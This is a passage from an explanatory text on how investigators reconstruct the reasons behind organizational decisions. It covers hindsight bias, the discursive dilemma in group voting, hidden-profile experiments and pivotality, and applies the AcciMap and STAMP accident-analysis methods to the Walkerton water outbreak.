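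Knowing the outcome can also make a decision look worse, even to a judge who has the same facts as the person who made it. Baron and Hershey (1988) distinguished facts known only to the decision-maker, facts known only to the later judge, and facts known to both. A judge who can't tell what the decision-maker knew shouldn't ignore the outcome, because a bad one may be a fair sign that there were warnings. The outcome adds little if the emails and test results have survived. In Boeing's case, the engineers' questions about the single sensor are on record, and they are better evidence of what people knew in 2016 than the crashes are.

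To guard against this bias, Vaughan read NASA's documents before interviewing the participants. This could not remove the bias completely, because she and the Rogers Commission both knew which of thousands of components had failed. Leon Ray's memos about the joint stand out today partly because nobody needs to read the memos about parts that worked.

### Inquiry reports as constructed accounts

The organizational researcher Andrew Brown applied these doubts to official inquiries. His *Making Sense of Inquiry Sensemaking* (2000) analyzes the report on Beverley Allitt, a nurse who murdered four children in an English hospital in 1991. His *Authoritative Sensemaking in a Public Inquiry Report* (2004) examines Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that exploded in 1988, killing 167 people.

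Brown read both reports as constructed accounts. Their authors had to choose among conflicting versions, put events in an order that made sense and persuade readers that their version was authoritative. He argued that such reports also help restore confidence in the institutions that failed. Their authors therefore have some reason to prefer a clear story with lessons to one in which nobody can say what happened.

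Cullen had to construct part of his account. He concluded that the night crew had probably started a pump without knowing that its safety valve was away for maintenance, and that flammable liquid had leaked from where the valve had been. Several people who could have confirmed this were dead. But he could compare the explanation with the survivors' evidence, the platform's procedures and technical tests, and some rival explanations fitted these much less well. Brown's analysis shows how a report persuades its readers, not whether it is right. In his own articles, Brown also selects from a long text and arranges the selections into an argument.

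In the Victorian inquiry, this criticism applies to Coate's finding that the 4:30 meeting decided by acquiescence, which is an interpretation. An inquiry set up to examine decisions is likely to look for one, and the word "acquiescence" gives a definite place and time to something that may have happened gradually throughout the afternoon. Grainger's statement of the police preference, however, is on a recording that would exist whatever Coate had concluded.

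The same distinction explains why the Rogers Commission and Vaughan disagreed so sharply. They drew on many of the same documents and interviews, and they broadly agreed about how deeply the O-rings had eroded, who took part in the teleconference and what Thiokol first recommended. They disagreed about what the managers had in mind and how to judge it. A reader can usually rely on a dated message that an inquiry quotes fairly. An inference about what two people said in an unrecorded call, such as Coate's about Eccles and Ashton, needs other evidence to support it. A general account of an organization's culture deserves the most caution, since the same records may support a different one.

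### Why a late reason can still be true

An explanation given after a decision may still be accurate. When Robert Lund told the commission why he had changed his mind about launching Challenger, seven people had died and he had every incentive to find an excuse. But his account, that he had felt he had to prove the motor would fail, fits Boisjoly's testimony about the same call.

Older records also rule out many of the accounts people could later give of a decision. GM's staff could call the engine stall an inconvenience, but they couldn't undo the company's 2004 recall of other vehicles for stalling.

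*Why Do Humans Reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that people's ability to reason evolved mainly to help them persuade others and judge other people's arguments. On this view, reaching a conclusion by intuition and then looking for arguments is a normal use of reasoning, not a corruption of it. Other people can test those arguments and reject the bad ones. The theory also predicts that people will put little effort into criticizing their own side, so reasoning works best when somebody disagrees. At Thiokol, the two engineers who disagreed gave up when they saw that the managers weren't listening.

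The need to justify a choice can also influence the choice itself. When Allan McDonald raised the prospect of a board of inquiry with NASA's managers, he was arguing that they should wait because they might have to justify their decision later. When a manager picks an option because it will be easiest to defend, the official memo will probably give the defense and leave out that motive.

### Signs that a reason caused the decision

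The first things to check are the document's date and whether it reached the people who decided. A reason that nobody had expressed until an investigator asked for one is weak evidence. An early date isn't conclusive, because people can commission an analysis to support a choice they have already made, and the mock jurors distorted the evidence while they were still reading it. Earlier drafts help, especially if they show that the author seriously considered a different answer.

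It also helps to check whether the decision changed when the official reason stopped being true. NASA kept flying the shuttle after O-ring damage had exceeded the calculated limit, and a summary for headquarters still cited the second ring after NASA had formally stopped relying on it. If an organization keeps to a decision after one reason after another has failed, something else probably explains it. In NASA's case this may have been the schedule, or a shared belief that the joint was safe.

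Investigators can also check whether people applied the same reasoning to similar cases, as the Center for Auto Safety did when it compared the ignition switch with GM's earlier recall for stalling.

An explanation's credibility also depends on its intended reader. People have little reason to invent an unflattering explanation for a colleague, so the Boeing entry about the cost of a "new buzzword" is more convincing than a statement prepared for Congress. The GM manager's wish to avoid NHTSA's attention is credible for the same reason. Private messages can still mislead, because employees boast, joke and repeat what they think their boss wants to hear.

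When only testimony is available, investigators should question witnesses separately and early, and ask what they did and saw before asking why. If several people separately give the same reason, that is stronger evidence than one polished account, unless they all got it from the same newspaper or lawyer. Even without a shared source, they may agree only because the reason sounds plausible, as the readers of *Rabbit, Run* did when they said a passage had affected them, though it had made no difference.

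## Formal models and laboratory experiments on group decisions

The inquiries into Challenger, the ignition switch and the 737 MAX seldom had a record of what each person thought before a meeting. Theorists and experimenters can check whether a group's decision matches any member's reasoning, because they set in advance what every member believes or knows.

### Three reviewers and one launch

Suppose three reviewers must decide whether to postpone a launch. They agree to postpone if the seal has failed before and cold makes it worse, and to launch otherwise. Reviewer A accepts both statements, B accepts only the first, and C accepts only the second.

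| | The seal has failed before | Cold makes it worse | Postpone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer has applied the rule correctly. But if the group takes a majority vote on each question, it accepts both reasons for postponing and then votes to launch, a combination of views that no reviewer holds.

If an inquiry later asked why the group had launched, B would answer that cold doesn't matter and C that the seal had never failed, though a majority had rejected each of those reasons. An investigator with all nine votes could still explain the launch completely from how the group combined them, but one with only the final vote would find two sincere people whose reasons contradict each other.

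Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) repeats an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. With the same votes as in the table, the defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote separately on the contract and the breach and base the verdict on the majority's answers. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

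In their more extreme workplace example, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition still has two votes out of three. If the company decides by voting on each condition, it gives up the pay rise even though every owner wanted to keep it.

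The pattern need not be rare. If each of the three reviewers had an independent 50 percent chance of accepting each statement, the pattern would appear in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, or about 9 percent. In a very large group, the figure would approach 25 percent. Real reviewers see the same data and influence one another, so the rate in actual committees could be very different.

### The List–Pettit theorem

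List and Pettit asked whether a better voting procedure could avoid the problem. They assumed that every member's views are complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, a member accepts each statement or its opposite, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the other statements he or she accepts. They wanted the group's views to meet the same standard, and they set three conditions for the procedure:

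- Universal domain: the procedure must work for every possible combination of such members' views.
- Anonymity: the result must stay the same if members swap views with one another, so no member counts for more than another.
- Systematicity: the group's view on a statement must depend only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

They proved that no procedure meets all of these requirements if the group has at least two members and must judge each of two independent statements, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

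The example of the three reviewers shows why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean the group's view on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. A and B accept that the seal has failed before, A and C accept that cold makes it worse, and B and C accept that the first two statements aren't both true. Each statement has two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, so it holds that the first two statements are both false and also that both are true. The same argument rules out simple majority voting, unanimity and any other threshold.

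The proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of members, one who accepts both statements and one who accepts neither. In even-numbered groups, a tie is enough to cause a problem.

List and Pettit acknowledged that systematicity is a demanding condition. A committee has good reason to treat "cold makes it worse" differently from "postpone the launch," since the first is a reason for the second. The theorem therefore doesn't show that committees must be irrational, but a committee that wants to be consistent in every case has to give up at least one of the theorem's conditions, and it may do so without noticing.

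### Ways out and what they cost

If the reviewers give up systematicity, they can vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever conclusion follows. They would then postpone the launch, although two of them think they shouldn't. This procedure also gives members an incentive to misreport their views. If B wants to launch and knows how the others will vote, he can deny that the seal has failed before, and the group will launch. The minutes would then contain a false reason that even an honest investigator might believe.

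People may also disagree about which statements are the reasons, since, as List and Pettit point out, one person's premise can be another's conclusion. The order in which a group votes can accidentally determine which statements serve as reasons. If the reviewers vote first on whether the seal has failed before and whether cold matters, they commit themselves to postponing. If they first agree that the seal has failed before and then vote against postponing, they can stay consistent only by concluding that cold doesn't matter, even though two of the three believe it does.

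The group can instead give up anonymity and let one person decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of company directors, which shareholders can challenge. The other members' views may then count for nothing, but an investigator has a named person to question, which Coate's inquiry in Victoria never had.

List (2002) proved in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the paradox also disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every statement, all those who accept it are on one side of those who reject it. Suppose that C changes his mind about cold and now accepts neither statement. The reviewers then line up as A, B, C, from most to least worried, and the majority's views are those of B, who stands in the middle. Whenever an odd number of members can be lined up this way, the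 majority's views match the middle member's. But nobody can guarantee that the members' views will fit this pattern, and discussion doesn't necessarily produce it.

A group can also require more than a simple majority. If it has three questions to settle and accepts only statements that more than two-thirds of its members support, its views can't contradict one another. Three reviewers would have to be unanimous, and since no statement has the support of all three, the group takes no position. The outcome then depends on the default. In the Challenger teleconference, according to Robert Lund, the default was to launch.

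List and Pettit also considered letting a group contradict itself or ignore what follows from its own views. They found neither option attractive, because such views would be a poor guide to action. A committee that votes on each agenda item and never compares the results takes this risk.

### How a standard moves

A group's earlier decisions can also constrain its later ones. In List and Pettit's example, a political party promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense, each time by majority vote. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, it must either make the cuts that the earlier votes imply or revise one of those votes. Reviewers who set limits for damage face a simpler version of this choice, because each approval can become the starting point for the next.

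Suppose that the original limit for wear on a part is 100 units, and that each review accepts up to 25 percent more than the last accepted value. If every review uses its full allowance, the accepted values grow like compound interest:

| Review | Accepted value | Increase over the last accepted value | Increase over the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 156 | 25% | 56% |
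| 3 | 195 | 25% | 95% |
| 4 | 244 | 25% | 144% |
| 5 | 305 | 25% | 205% |
| 6 | 381 | 25% | 281% |

If each of six reviews raises the wear limit by 25 percent, the part may end up wearing about 3.8 times as much as the original limit allowed (1.25^6 ≈ 3.81). Six different committees could each have approved a 25 percent increase without any of them considering the total increase of 281 percent.

If reviewers apply the same 25 percent tolerance to the original limit, no value above 125 passes, so they would reject 156 at the second review.

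A standard can rise even if the damage doesn't get steadily worse. Suppose that five inspections find wear of 120, 90, 140, 110 and 170 units, and that reviewers allow 25 percent more than the highest value they have accepted so far. All five pass. Accepting 120 raises the allowance to 150, so 140 is acceptable, and accepting 140 raises it to 175, so 170 is acceptable. The lower readings in between don't reduce the allowance. Because the readings go up and down, a reviewer might not notice a trend. The third reading would have failed a check against the original limit.

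Keeping the original limit also has a drawback, because the limit may have been a guess and later tests can show that a part is stronger than its designers thought. Reviewers can allow for this by stating the total departure from the original limit each time and asking whether the evidence supports all of it. The survival of one more part is usually weak evidence about how much margin remains.

The 25 percent figure is an assumption, and this arithmetic only shows what follows from it. NASA's reviewers did compare new O-ring damage with the damage earlier flights had survived, but they also had a calculated limit, and their standard didn't grow by a fixed percentage.

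### Hidden profiles

In the examples so far, every member has seen the same information. Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to study groups whose members start with different facts. In this task, the facts that everyone knows favor a worse option, while the facts that favor the better one are scattered among the members.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each would vote guilty, having more evidence against the suspect than for him, even though the group together knows three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

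Stasser and Titus (1985) established this line of research with an experiment reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students at Miami University read about three imaginary candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The remaining facts were neutral.

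In 18 groups, every member read all the facts, and 15 of these groups (83 percent) chose A. In the other groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones. At least one member had read each good point, so a group could have pieced together A's full profile through discussion. Only 7 of these 38 groups (18 percent) chose A. The researchers had told all participants that other members might have information they lacked.

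Discussion tended to strengthen the initial mistake. In groups where the reading favored B, support for B rose from 61 percent of members before discussion to 75 percent afterwards. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the meeting, although most of them had already known those points.

Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they gave two members material that favored B and two members material that favored C. These groups did no better. All seven groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred A before the discussion.

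Later researchers have repeatedly found the same difficulty. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts. Larger groups talked longer but spent a greater share of the time on facts everybody already knew.

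Group size may have different effects online. Tausczik and Huang tested discussion groups of 4 to 32 people and found that people in medium-sized groups did best. Larger groups shared more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

### Why the facts stay hidden

Part of the explanation is simple probability. A fact comes up if at least one person who knows it mentions it. If each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member of a four-person group comes up 30 percent of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time. A group can therefore spend most of its discussion on facts everyone already knew, even if nobody conceals anything.

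Stasser and Titus thought that people also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. Social rewards may add to the bias in what people mention. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that group members rate one another as more capable when they mention facts everybody knows. Experts and leaders, whose standing is already secure, bring up more of the facts only they know.

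*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment in which groups chose the worse option most of the time, even though members had the same preferences about the options and were paid for a good decision. These conditions made it less likely that members withheld facts because they wanted different things.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone had, but they made better decisions only when they talked more about the facts that not everyone had.

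But even a complete exchange of facts may not be enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested individuals instead of groups. Each participant in their first experiment read partial information about job candidates, then a written discussion that contained all the facts. Across the two experiments, participants hardly ever solved the hidden profile. As the paper's title suggests, people judge new facts in light of what they already prefer.

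This makes divided knowledge harder to diagnose. Even if one person receives all the facts, they may already have a view when they read them. GM's staff, for example, had a police report that tied the switch to the airbags, but by then the company had spent years treating the stall as an inconvenience. Finding such a report in someone's files shows that the person could have known, but not that they understood it. An innocent failure to understand can look the same in the files as a decision to keep quiet.

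### When one refusal changes nothing

People may also go along with harm that they fully understand, because they expect it to happen anyway. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested what happens when people think their choice probably isn't pivotal, meaning that it won't change the outcome.

Participants in one experiment, mostly students in Bonn, could take 10 euros and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. They watched a video of the killing before they chose. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money.

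Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without communicating. Each person could take 10 euros or refuse it, but if anyone in the group took the money, eight mice died. 58.6 percent of the people took it, and the mice in every group died.

The second of those results depends mainly on the rule. If being in a group had changed nobody's behavior, 46 percent of people would still have taken the money, and the chance that all eight members of a group refused would have been 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7 percent. Nearly all the mice would still have died. If the rule had required all eight people to take the money before any mouse died, a group's mice would have died about once in 500 tries at the same 46 percent rate. People might well choose differently under such a rule, but the difference in death rates between the two rules is far larger than the 12.6 points by which being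 in a group changed individual choices.

Falk and colleagues explained the change in behavior with a short calculation. If a person thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the other seven will all refuse, refusing means giving up 10 euros for a 25 percent chance of saving the mice. This is worthwhile only if saving them matters to her more than four times as much as the money. In general, the required multiple is one divided by the probability that her choice decides the outcome.

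Participants who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often, which fits this account. Falk and colleagues asked participants to estimate their chance of being pivotal after they had chosen, so they could have adjusted their estimates to excuse their choice. But in a second experiment, outside observers with nothing to excuse gave similar estimates on average. Not everyone followed this logic, since 17.9 percent of those who were certain their choice made no difference still refused the money.

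The second experiment matters because the increase with mice was only just statistically significant. Participants chose between keeping 10 euros and giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money, compared with 58.3 percent of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice canceled the whole donation. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the same groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

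In a third version, group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Overall, 72.1 percent of participants took the 10 euros, and only 2 of 30 groups preserved the donation. Once somebody had canceled the donation, 145 of the 153 people who chose later took the money.

Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide losses as chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, described the same reasoning. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it." Thompson also rejected this excuse, and under his test everyone who took the money is a cause of the harm.

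Organizations can also arrange for people to feel this way. Falk and colleagues give the example of firing squads, in which several people shoot at once and one may unknowingly have a blank cartridge. The executioners can't tell who killed the prisoner, but whoever designed the procedure can explain why it works that way.

In these experiments, unlike in cases of divided knowledge, everyone knew what would happen and had an obvious reason for their choice. A manager who goes along with something harmful because a colleague would do it anyway is in a similar position. The outcome may be hard to trace to one person, but each person involved could explain their part.

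### From laboratory rates to a particular company

The experiments measure the size of each effect in small groups of mostly young strangers who meet once. Employees have bosses, careers and years of shared history. They can also consult files and return to a question later, so the effects could be weaker or stronger in a company.

Experimenters also create the conditions that mislead the group. Stasser and Titus divided the facts among members so that most would prefer the wrong candidate. They didn't study how often facts are divided that way in ordinary life, so their results alone can't show that a real group's bad decision had the same cause.

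Assume, generously, that the experiment's error rates applied to a company. Its committees would miss the best option 82 percent of the time when the facts were divided among members as they were in the experiment, and 17 percent of the time when every member had all the facts. If half of the company's decisions were made with facts divided this way, those decisions would account for about 83 percent of its bad ones. If only one in ten were, they would account for about 35 percent. The experiment doesn't measure how often facts are divided this way in companies, so an investigator can't use it to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

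The investigator still needs evidence from the company itself. GM's committees left too little to establish a group-level result, and the theorem shows only that one was possible there. The evidence for pivotality would be a message, written at the time, in which somebody said that refusing would make no difference.

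## AcciMap and STAMP as methods for explaining accidents

In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure contaminated the drinking water of Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 became ill. Stan Koebel, who managed the town's water utility, had received a laboratory report of the contamination but kept it from health officials who were searching for the source. At the public inquiry, the provincial government argued that Koebel or the utility was solely responsible.

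The inquiry's final report rejected that argument. Koebel's conduct doesn't explain why the laboratory had reported only to him, or why nobody had stopped the utility from falsifying its records for years. Accident researchers have developed methods for answering such questions. AcciMap is a diagram of an accident's causes, arranged by level from government down to equipment. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats an accident as a failure to enforce the limits that keep people safe. Researchers have applied both to Walkerton.

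### What a chain of events leaves out

*A Systems Theoretic Approach to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, Daouk and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the events mainly from the inquiry's report. Heavy rain between 8 and 12 May carried the manure to Well 5, one of three wells that supplied the town. Koebel's brother Frank, the utility's foreman, checked the well over the next few days but didn't measure how much chlorine was left in the water. A low reading is a sign that contamination is using up the disinfectant. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Events in Walkerton in May 2000*, because the operators skipped these checks, they didn't know that contaminated water was entering the system.

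On 15 May Stan Koebel returned from more than a week away, switched on Well 7, and learned that nobody had installed its new chlorinator. He let the well pump untreated water until 19 May. On 17 May the laboratory told him that water samples from the system contained *E. coli*. He tried to fix the problem by flushing the pipes with extra chlorine. When health officials called, he said the water was okay. He later had his brother alter the log for Well 7. The local health unit told residents to boil their water on 21 May, and the first person died the next day.

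Tracing these events one by one leads an investigator to Koebel, but it doesn't explain why Well 5 had no automatic monitor or why earlier inspections had missed the false records. Koebel's motive for lying also does little to explain the contamination, because he was afraid that officials would find out about Well 7, and the bacteria had come in through Well 5.

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained why so many accident investigations end with one person's mistake. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pointed out that people almost never follow work rules to the letter, because the people who write them can't foresee every situation. Civil servants can even go on strike by obeying every rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone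 normally did. In Rasmussen's view, accident reviews often named human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 percent of cases partly because investigators stopped looking once they found such a person.

At General Motors, a chain of events ending with Ray DeGiorgio would likewise leave the other engineers' decisions of 2005 unexplained.

### How ordinary work drifts toward an accident

Rasmussen pictured work as happening inside a space with three boundaries. The company fails economically past one boundary, the workload becomes unacceptable past another, and the work is no longer safe past the third. People inside the space keep trying small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas.

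Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to do the job with less effort. Both pressures move these variations toward the limit of safe operation. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them going. Eventually a normal variation in somebody's behavior can set off an accident.

Hazardous plants usually have several safeguards, so that a single failure does no harm. Rasmussen argued that this also hides the drift, because breaching one safeguard has no immediate visible effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a plant has three safeguards, that each fails independently on one day in 100, and that an accident happens only if all three fail on the same day. The plant can expect an accident about once in 2,700 years. If workers stop using one safeguard, it can expect an accident about every 27 years, and they may work for years without seeing any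 effect. If another department then stops using a second, the plant can expect an accident about every 100 days. A person therefore can't judge whether a shortcut is safe without knowing which safeguards other people have already stopped using.

Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the accident includes equipment that added weight, routines that allowed excess cargo, too many passengers, time pressure, and a transfer to a harbor with a different kind of berth. People in separate departments and organizations made these choices, each trying to do their work efficiently. They had no overview of how their choices fit together, though someone analyzing the accident afterwards can easily see it.

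He also found in his field studies that decisions were hard to isolate. People who know their work well normally choose among familiar actions, using only the information they need to tell those actions apart, rather than analyzing the situation from the beginning. When an investigator later asks when and why they decided, there may have been no separate decision to explain.

NASA's standard shifted through a series of signed approvals, each based on the one before. The drift Rasmussen described may leave no approvals, because many people adjust their own routines without asking permission. In Walkerton, some of the bad practices went back 20 years, and Koebel left them in place when he became manager.

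The model predicts which way a company will move but not how fast, and it gives no way to measure how close the company is to the boundary. Rasmussen supported it with court reports on disasters, including those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. He did not compare these with organizations that had faced similar pressure and had no accident, so the evidence can't show how often pressure leads to disaster. He expected people to use up any extra safety margin. As a remedy, he preferred to show them where the boundary was and let them practice working near it.

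### How to draw an AcciMap

Rasmussen's article contains an early AcciMap of an accident in which a truck left the road and spilled oil into a drinking water supply. The map has six levels: government policy and budgeting, regulators and associations, local government, company planning, physical processes and people's actions, and equipment and surroundings. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) developed the approach further. Later versions use more or fewer levels.

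HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a guide from an oil and gas industry group, gives a procedure that an analyst can follow:

1. Review the evidence and write the immediate causes, such as equipment failures and people's actions, in the bottom rows. Include a factor only if the accident would not have happened without it.
2. Take each immediate cause, ask how it came about, and write the answers in the rows above.
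3. Draw an arrow from A down to B if B would probably not have happened without A and no other factor needs to come between them. One cause can have several effects, and one effect can have several causes.
4. Fill the gaps until every chain runs unbroken down to the accident, and combine causes that appear twice.
5. Go through every arrow again and check that removing the cause would probably have prevented both its effect and the accident.
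6. For each cause that somebody could change, write a recommendation and name the party that should carry it out.

HPOG admits that an analyst could in theory follow any chain back to the big bang. Its stopping rule requires each chain to reach at least the organizational level and leaves the analyst to judge how many factors a reader needs to understand the accident. The map should include those factors and no more. HPOG also tells analysts not to name individuals at the organizational level or above, so they should write "inadequate pilot training" there, not that a particular pilot lacked training.

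### Walkerton as an AcciMap

Vicente and Christoffersen published an AcciMap of the outbreak in 2006, based on the inquiry's 700-page report. They found that factors at all levels interacted, from the local geography and the workers' practices to weak oversight and provincial budget cuts. The simplified map below follows HPOG's steps and uses facts from Leveson and colleagues' account, rather than reproducing Vicente and Christoffersen's diagram.

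| Level | Main causes |
|---|---|
| Provincial government | Cut the environment ministry's budget by 42 percent; closed the public water-testing laboratories in 1996 without requiring private ones to report bad results to officials |
| Environment ministry | Didn't apply a 1994 monitoring requirement to existing wells; didn't check whether the utility had fixed problems found in 1998 |
| Town and utility | Elected commissioners concentrated on finances and left operations to the manager; staff had little training in water safety |
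| People's actions | Operators skipped chlorine checks and made false log entries; Koebel withheld the test results |
| Physical conditions | Manure near a shallow well in fractured rock; unusually heavy rain |

One chain in this map starts in 1979, when the ministry approved Well 5 without special operating conditions, although it knew that surface contamination could reach the groundwater there. In 1994 new provincial guidelines called for continuous monitoring of chlorine and cloudiness at wells that surface water could affect. The ministry had no program for checking which existing wells needed monitoring, so Well 5 never got a monitor. Leveson and colleagues concluded that automatic monitors and shutoff valves would have prevented the deaths and illness. If they are right, every arrow in this chain passes HPOG's test.

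The budget cuts are harder to place on the map. An arrow from the cuts to the inspectors' failure to notice the false records is open to doubt. The ministry had already missed the bad chlorination practices in 1991, several years before most of the cuts, and it had not told inspectors to review the operating records thoroughly, so they might have missed the practices again even with more money. An arrow from the cuts to the missing follow-up after the 1998 inspection is easier to defend, because by then the ministry was severely short of inspectors. Both arrows would look the same on the finished map, although the evidence for them is very different.

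### How a STAMP analysis works

Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a property of a whole system and as a matter of control. An engineer can test whether a valve is reliable (does what its specification requires), but can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by comparing it with a target and switching the heating on or off. A ministry similarly controls a water utility through rules and inspections.

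A controller, whether a person, an agency or a machine, needs four things:

- a goal, such as keeping contaminated water away from the public;
- some way of acting on the process it controls;
- a model of that process, which for a person means a set of beliefs about it;
- feedback that keeps the model accurate.

A thermostat whose thermometer is stuck at a low reading will keep heating a hot room, even though its switch works. Leveson and colleagues look for faults like this throughout an organization and its regulators.

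The analysis begins with the hazard and the safety constraint, a condition that must hold to keep people safe. At Walkerton, the hazard was that the public would drink contaminated water. The constraint was that the water had to stay clean, and that health officials had to reduce the public's exposure if it became contaminated.

The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who was supposed to control whom and what information was supposed to come back. In Ontario it ran from the provincial government through the ministries to the utility and its wells, with the health unit and the laboratories connected to several of these bodies. For each controller, the analyst records its responsibilities, what it did wrong, what it believed, the feedback it received and the circumstances it worked in. The analyst next examines whether controllers with overlapping duties coordinated their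 work.

Finally, the analyst compares the structure as designed with the one that existed at the time of the accident and asks how it changed. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the accident-analysis procedure that Leveson built on STAMP. The Walkerton paper doesn't use that name but contains the same main elements.

### What each controller believed

At Walkerton, nearly every controller had an inaccurate picture of the water system:

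| Controller | What it believed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Utility operators | Untreated water was safe to drink | Training, and daily chlorine readings |
| Utility commissioners | Koebel would correct the problems found in 1998 | Any check that he had done so |
| Private laboratory | Test results were confidential to its client | Knowledge of the provincial reporting guidelines |
| Health unit | It would hear about bad test results | The results themselves |
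| Environment ministry | The utility was fixing its problems | A follow-up inspection |

The operators don't seem to have thought they were putting anyone in danger, which helps explain why they behaved as they did. They often drank untreated water at the wells, and residents had complained about the taste of chlorine.

The health unit's mistake had a longer history. Before 1996, government laboratories tested the town's water and shared the results with the responsible agencies. When private laboratories took over, notifying officials of bad results remained a guideline, not a legal requirement. The health unit asked for and received the environment ministry's assurance that it would still get such results. In 1997 the health minister asked the environment minister to change the law to ensure that the proper authorities would be notified. The environment minister declined, saying the guidelines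 were enough.

Between January and April 2000, the laboratory then testing Walkerton's water notified the environment ministry five times about bacteria. The ministry phoned the utility, accepted its assurances and didn't tell the local medical officer, although the law required it to. In May the utility changed laboratories. The new one didn't know about the guidelines and reported only to its client, so the result went to Koebel on 17 May.

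If the laboratory had also told the health unit that day, officials could have warned residents up to four days earlier. That would probably have spared some people, but not everyone, because bacteria had been entering the system since 12 May.

The 1998 inspection report shows a different problem. It recorded *E. coli* in treated water increasingly often and chlorine below the required level. The commissioners asked Koebel for an explanation and accepted his promise to fix things. The mayor and the town left it to the utility, and the health inspector filed the report, assuming the ministry would act. They all had the same facts from the report, but each thought somebody else was dealing with the problem.

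Leveson and colleagues use the term asynchronous evolution for when one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it don't. In Ontario, large factory farms had replaced smaller ones while the wells stayed the same. By 2000, the animals in the county around Walkerton produced as much waste as 1.6 million people, although only 60,000 people lived there. The town also kept relying on the commissioners for oversight after they had become less expert in running a water system.

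### What the two analyses miss

An AcciMap fits on one page and shows how a budget decision could affect a well. It doesn't record what anyone believed, and its arrows can't show how strong the evidence for each link is. STAMP adds beliefs, missing feedback and change over time, but the analysis is much longer. Leveson and colleagues also drew a diagram of how falling oversight, weaker reporting and further cuts might reinforce one another, but they gave no numerical results to test it.

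*A socio-ecological autopsy of the E. coli O157:H7 outbreak in Walkerton, Ontario* (Ali, 2004) argued that popular accounts of such disasters focus on individuals or politicians and play down ecological factors. This criticism partly applies to the STAMP analysis, which covers the rock, rain and farms in some detail, but its diagram of changes over time leaves out how the manure reached the well water.

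Neither method reliably distinguishes ignorance of a risk from willingness to accept it. Leveson and colleagues suggest that Ontario's leaders disregarded warnings because they believed the water controls were in better shape than they were. But in January 2000 ministry staff told the government that, with private laboratories, there was no longer any mechanism to ensure that the ministry and the medical officer heard about problems. The inquiry found evidence that the most senior decision-makers considered the risks manageable, but no evidence that anyone had properly assessed them.

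One piece of evidence suggests a less innocent explanation. Leveson and colleagues cite a magazine article reporting that senior ministry officials warned in 1997 that the cuts could expose the ministry to negligence lawsuits. The government reportedly responded with a law that prevented such suits. If so, it had at least considered that something might go wrong. But a magazine article is weaker evidence than the inquiry's findings, and the law doesn't show that anyone expected people in Walkerton to die.

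Walkerton therefore combines several of the conditions that make decisions hard to explain. Koebel's silence is a clear case of hidden purpose, though he also didn't understand how dangerous *E. coli* could be. Knowledge about Well 5 was divided, because the ministry had information about the well's vulnerability in its files, but inspectors didn't look for it and couldn't easily have found it. A diagram can include both facts, but the analyst still needs letters, logs and testimony to tell hidden purpose from divided knowledge.

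### Whether analysts agree

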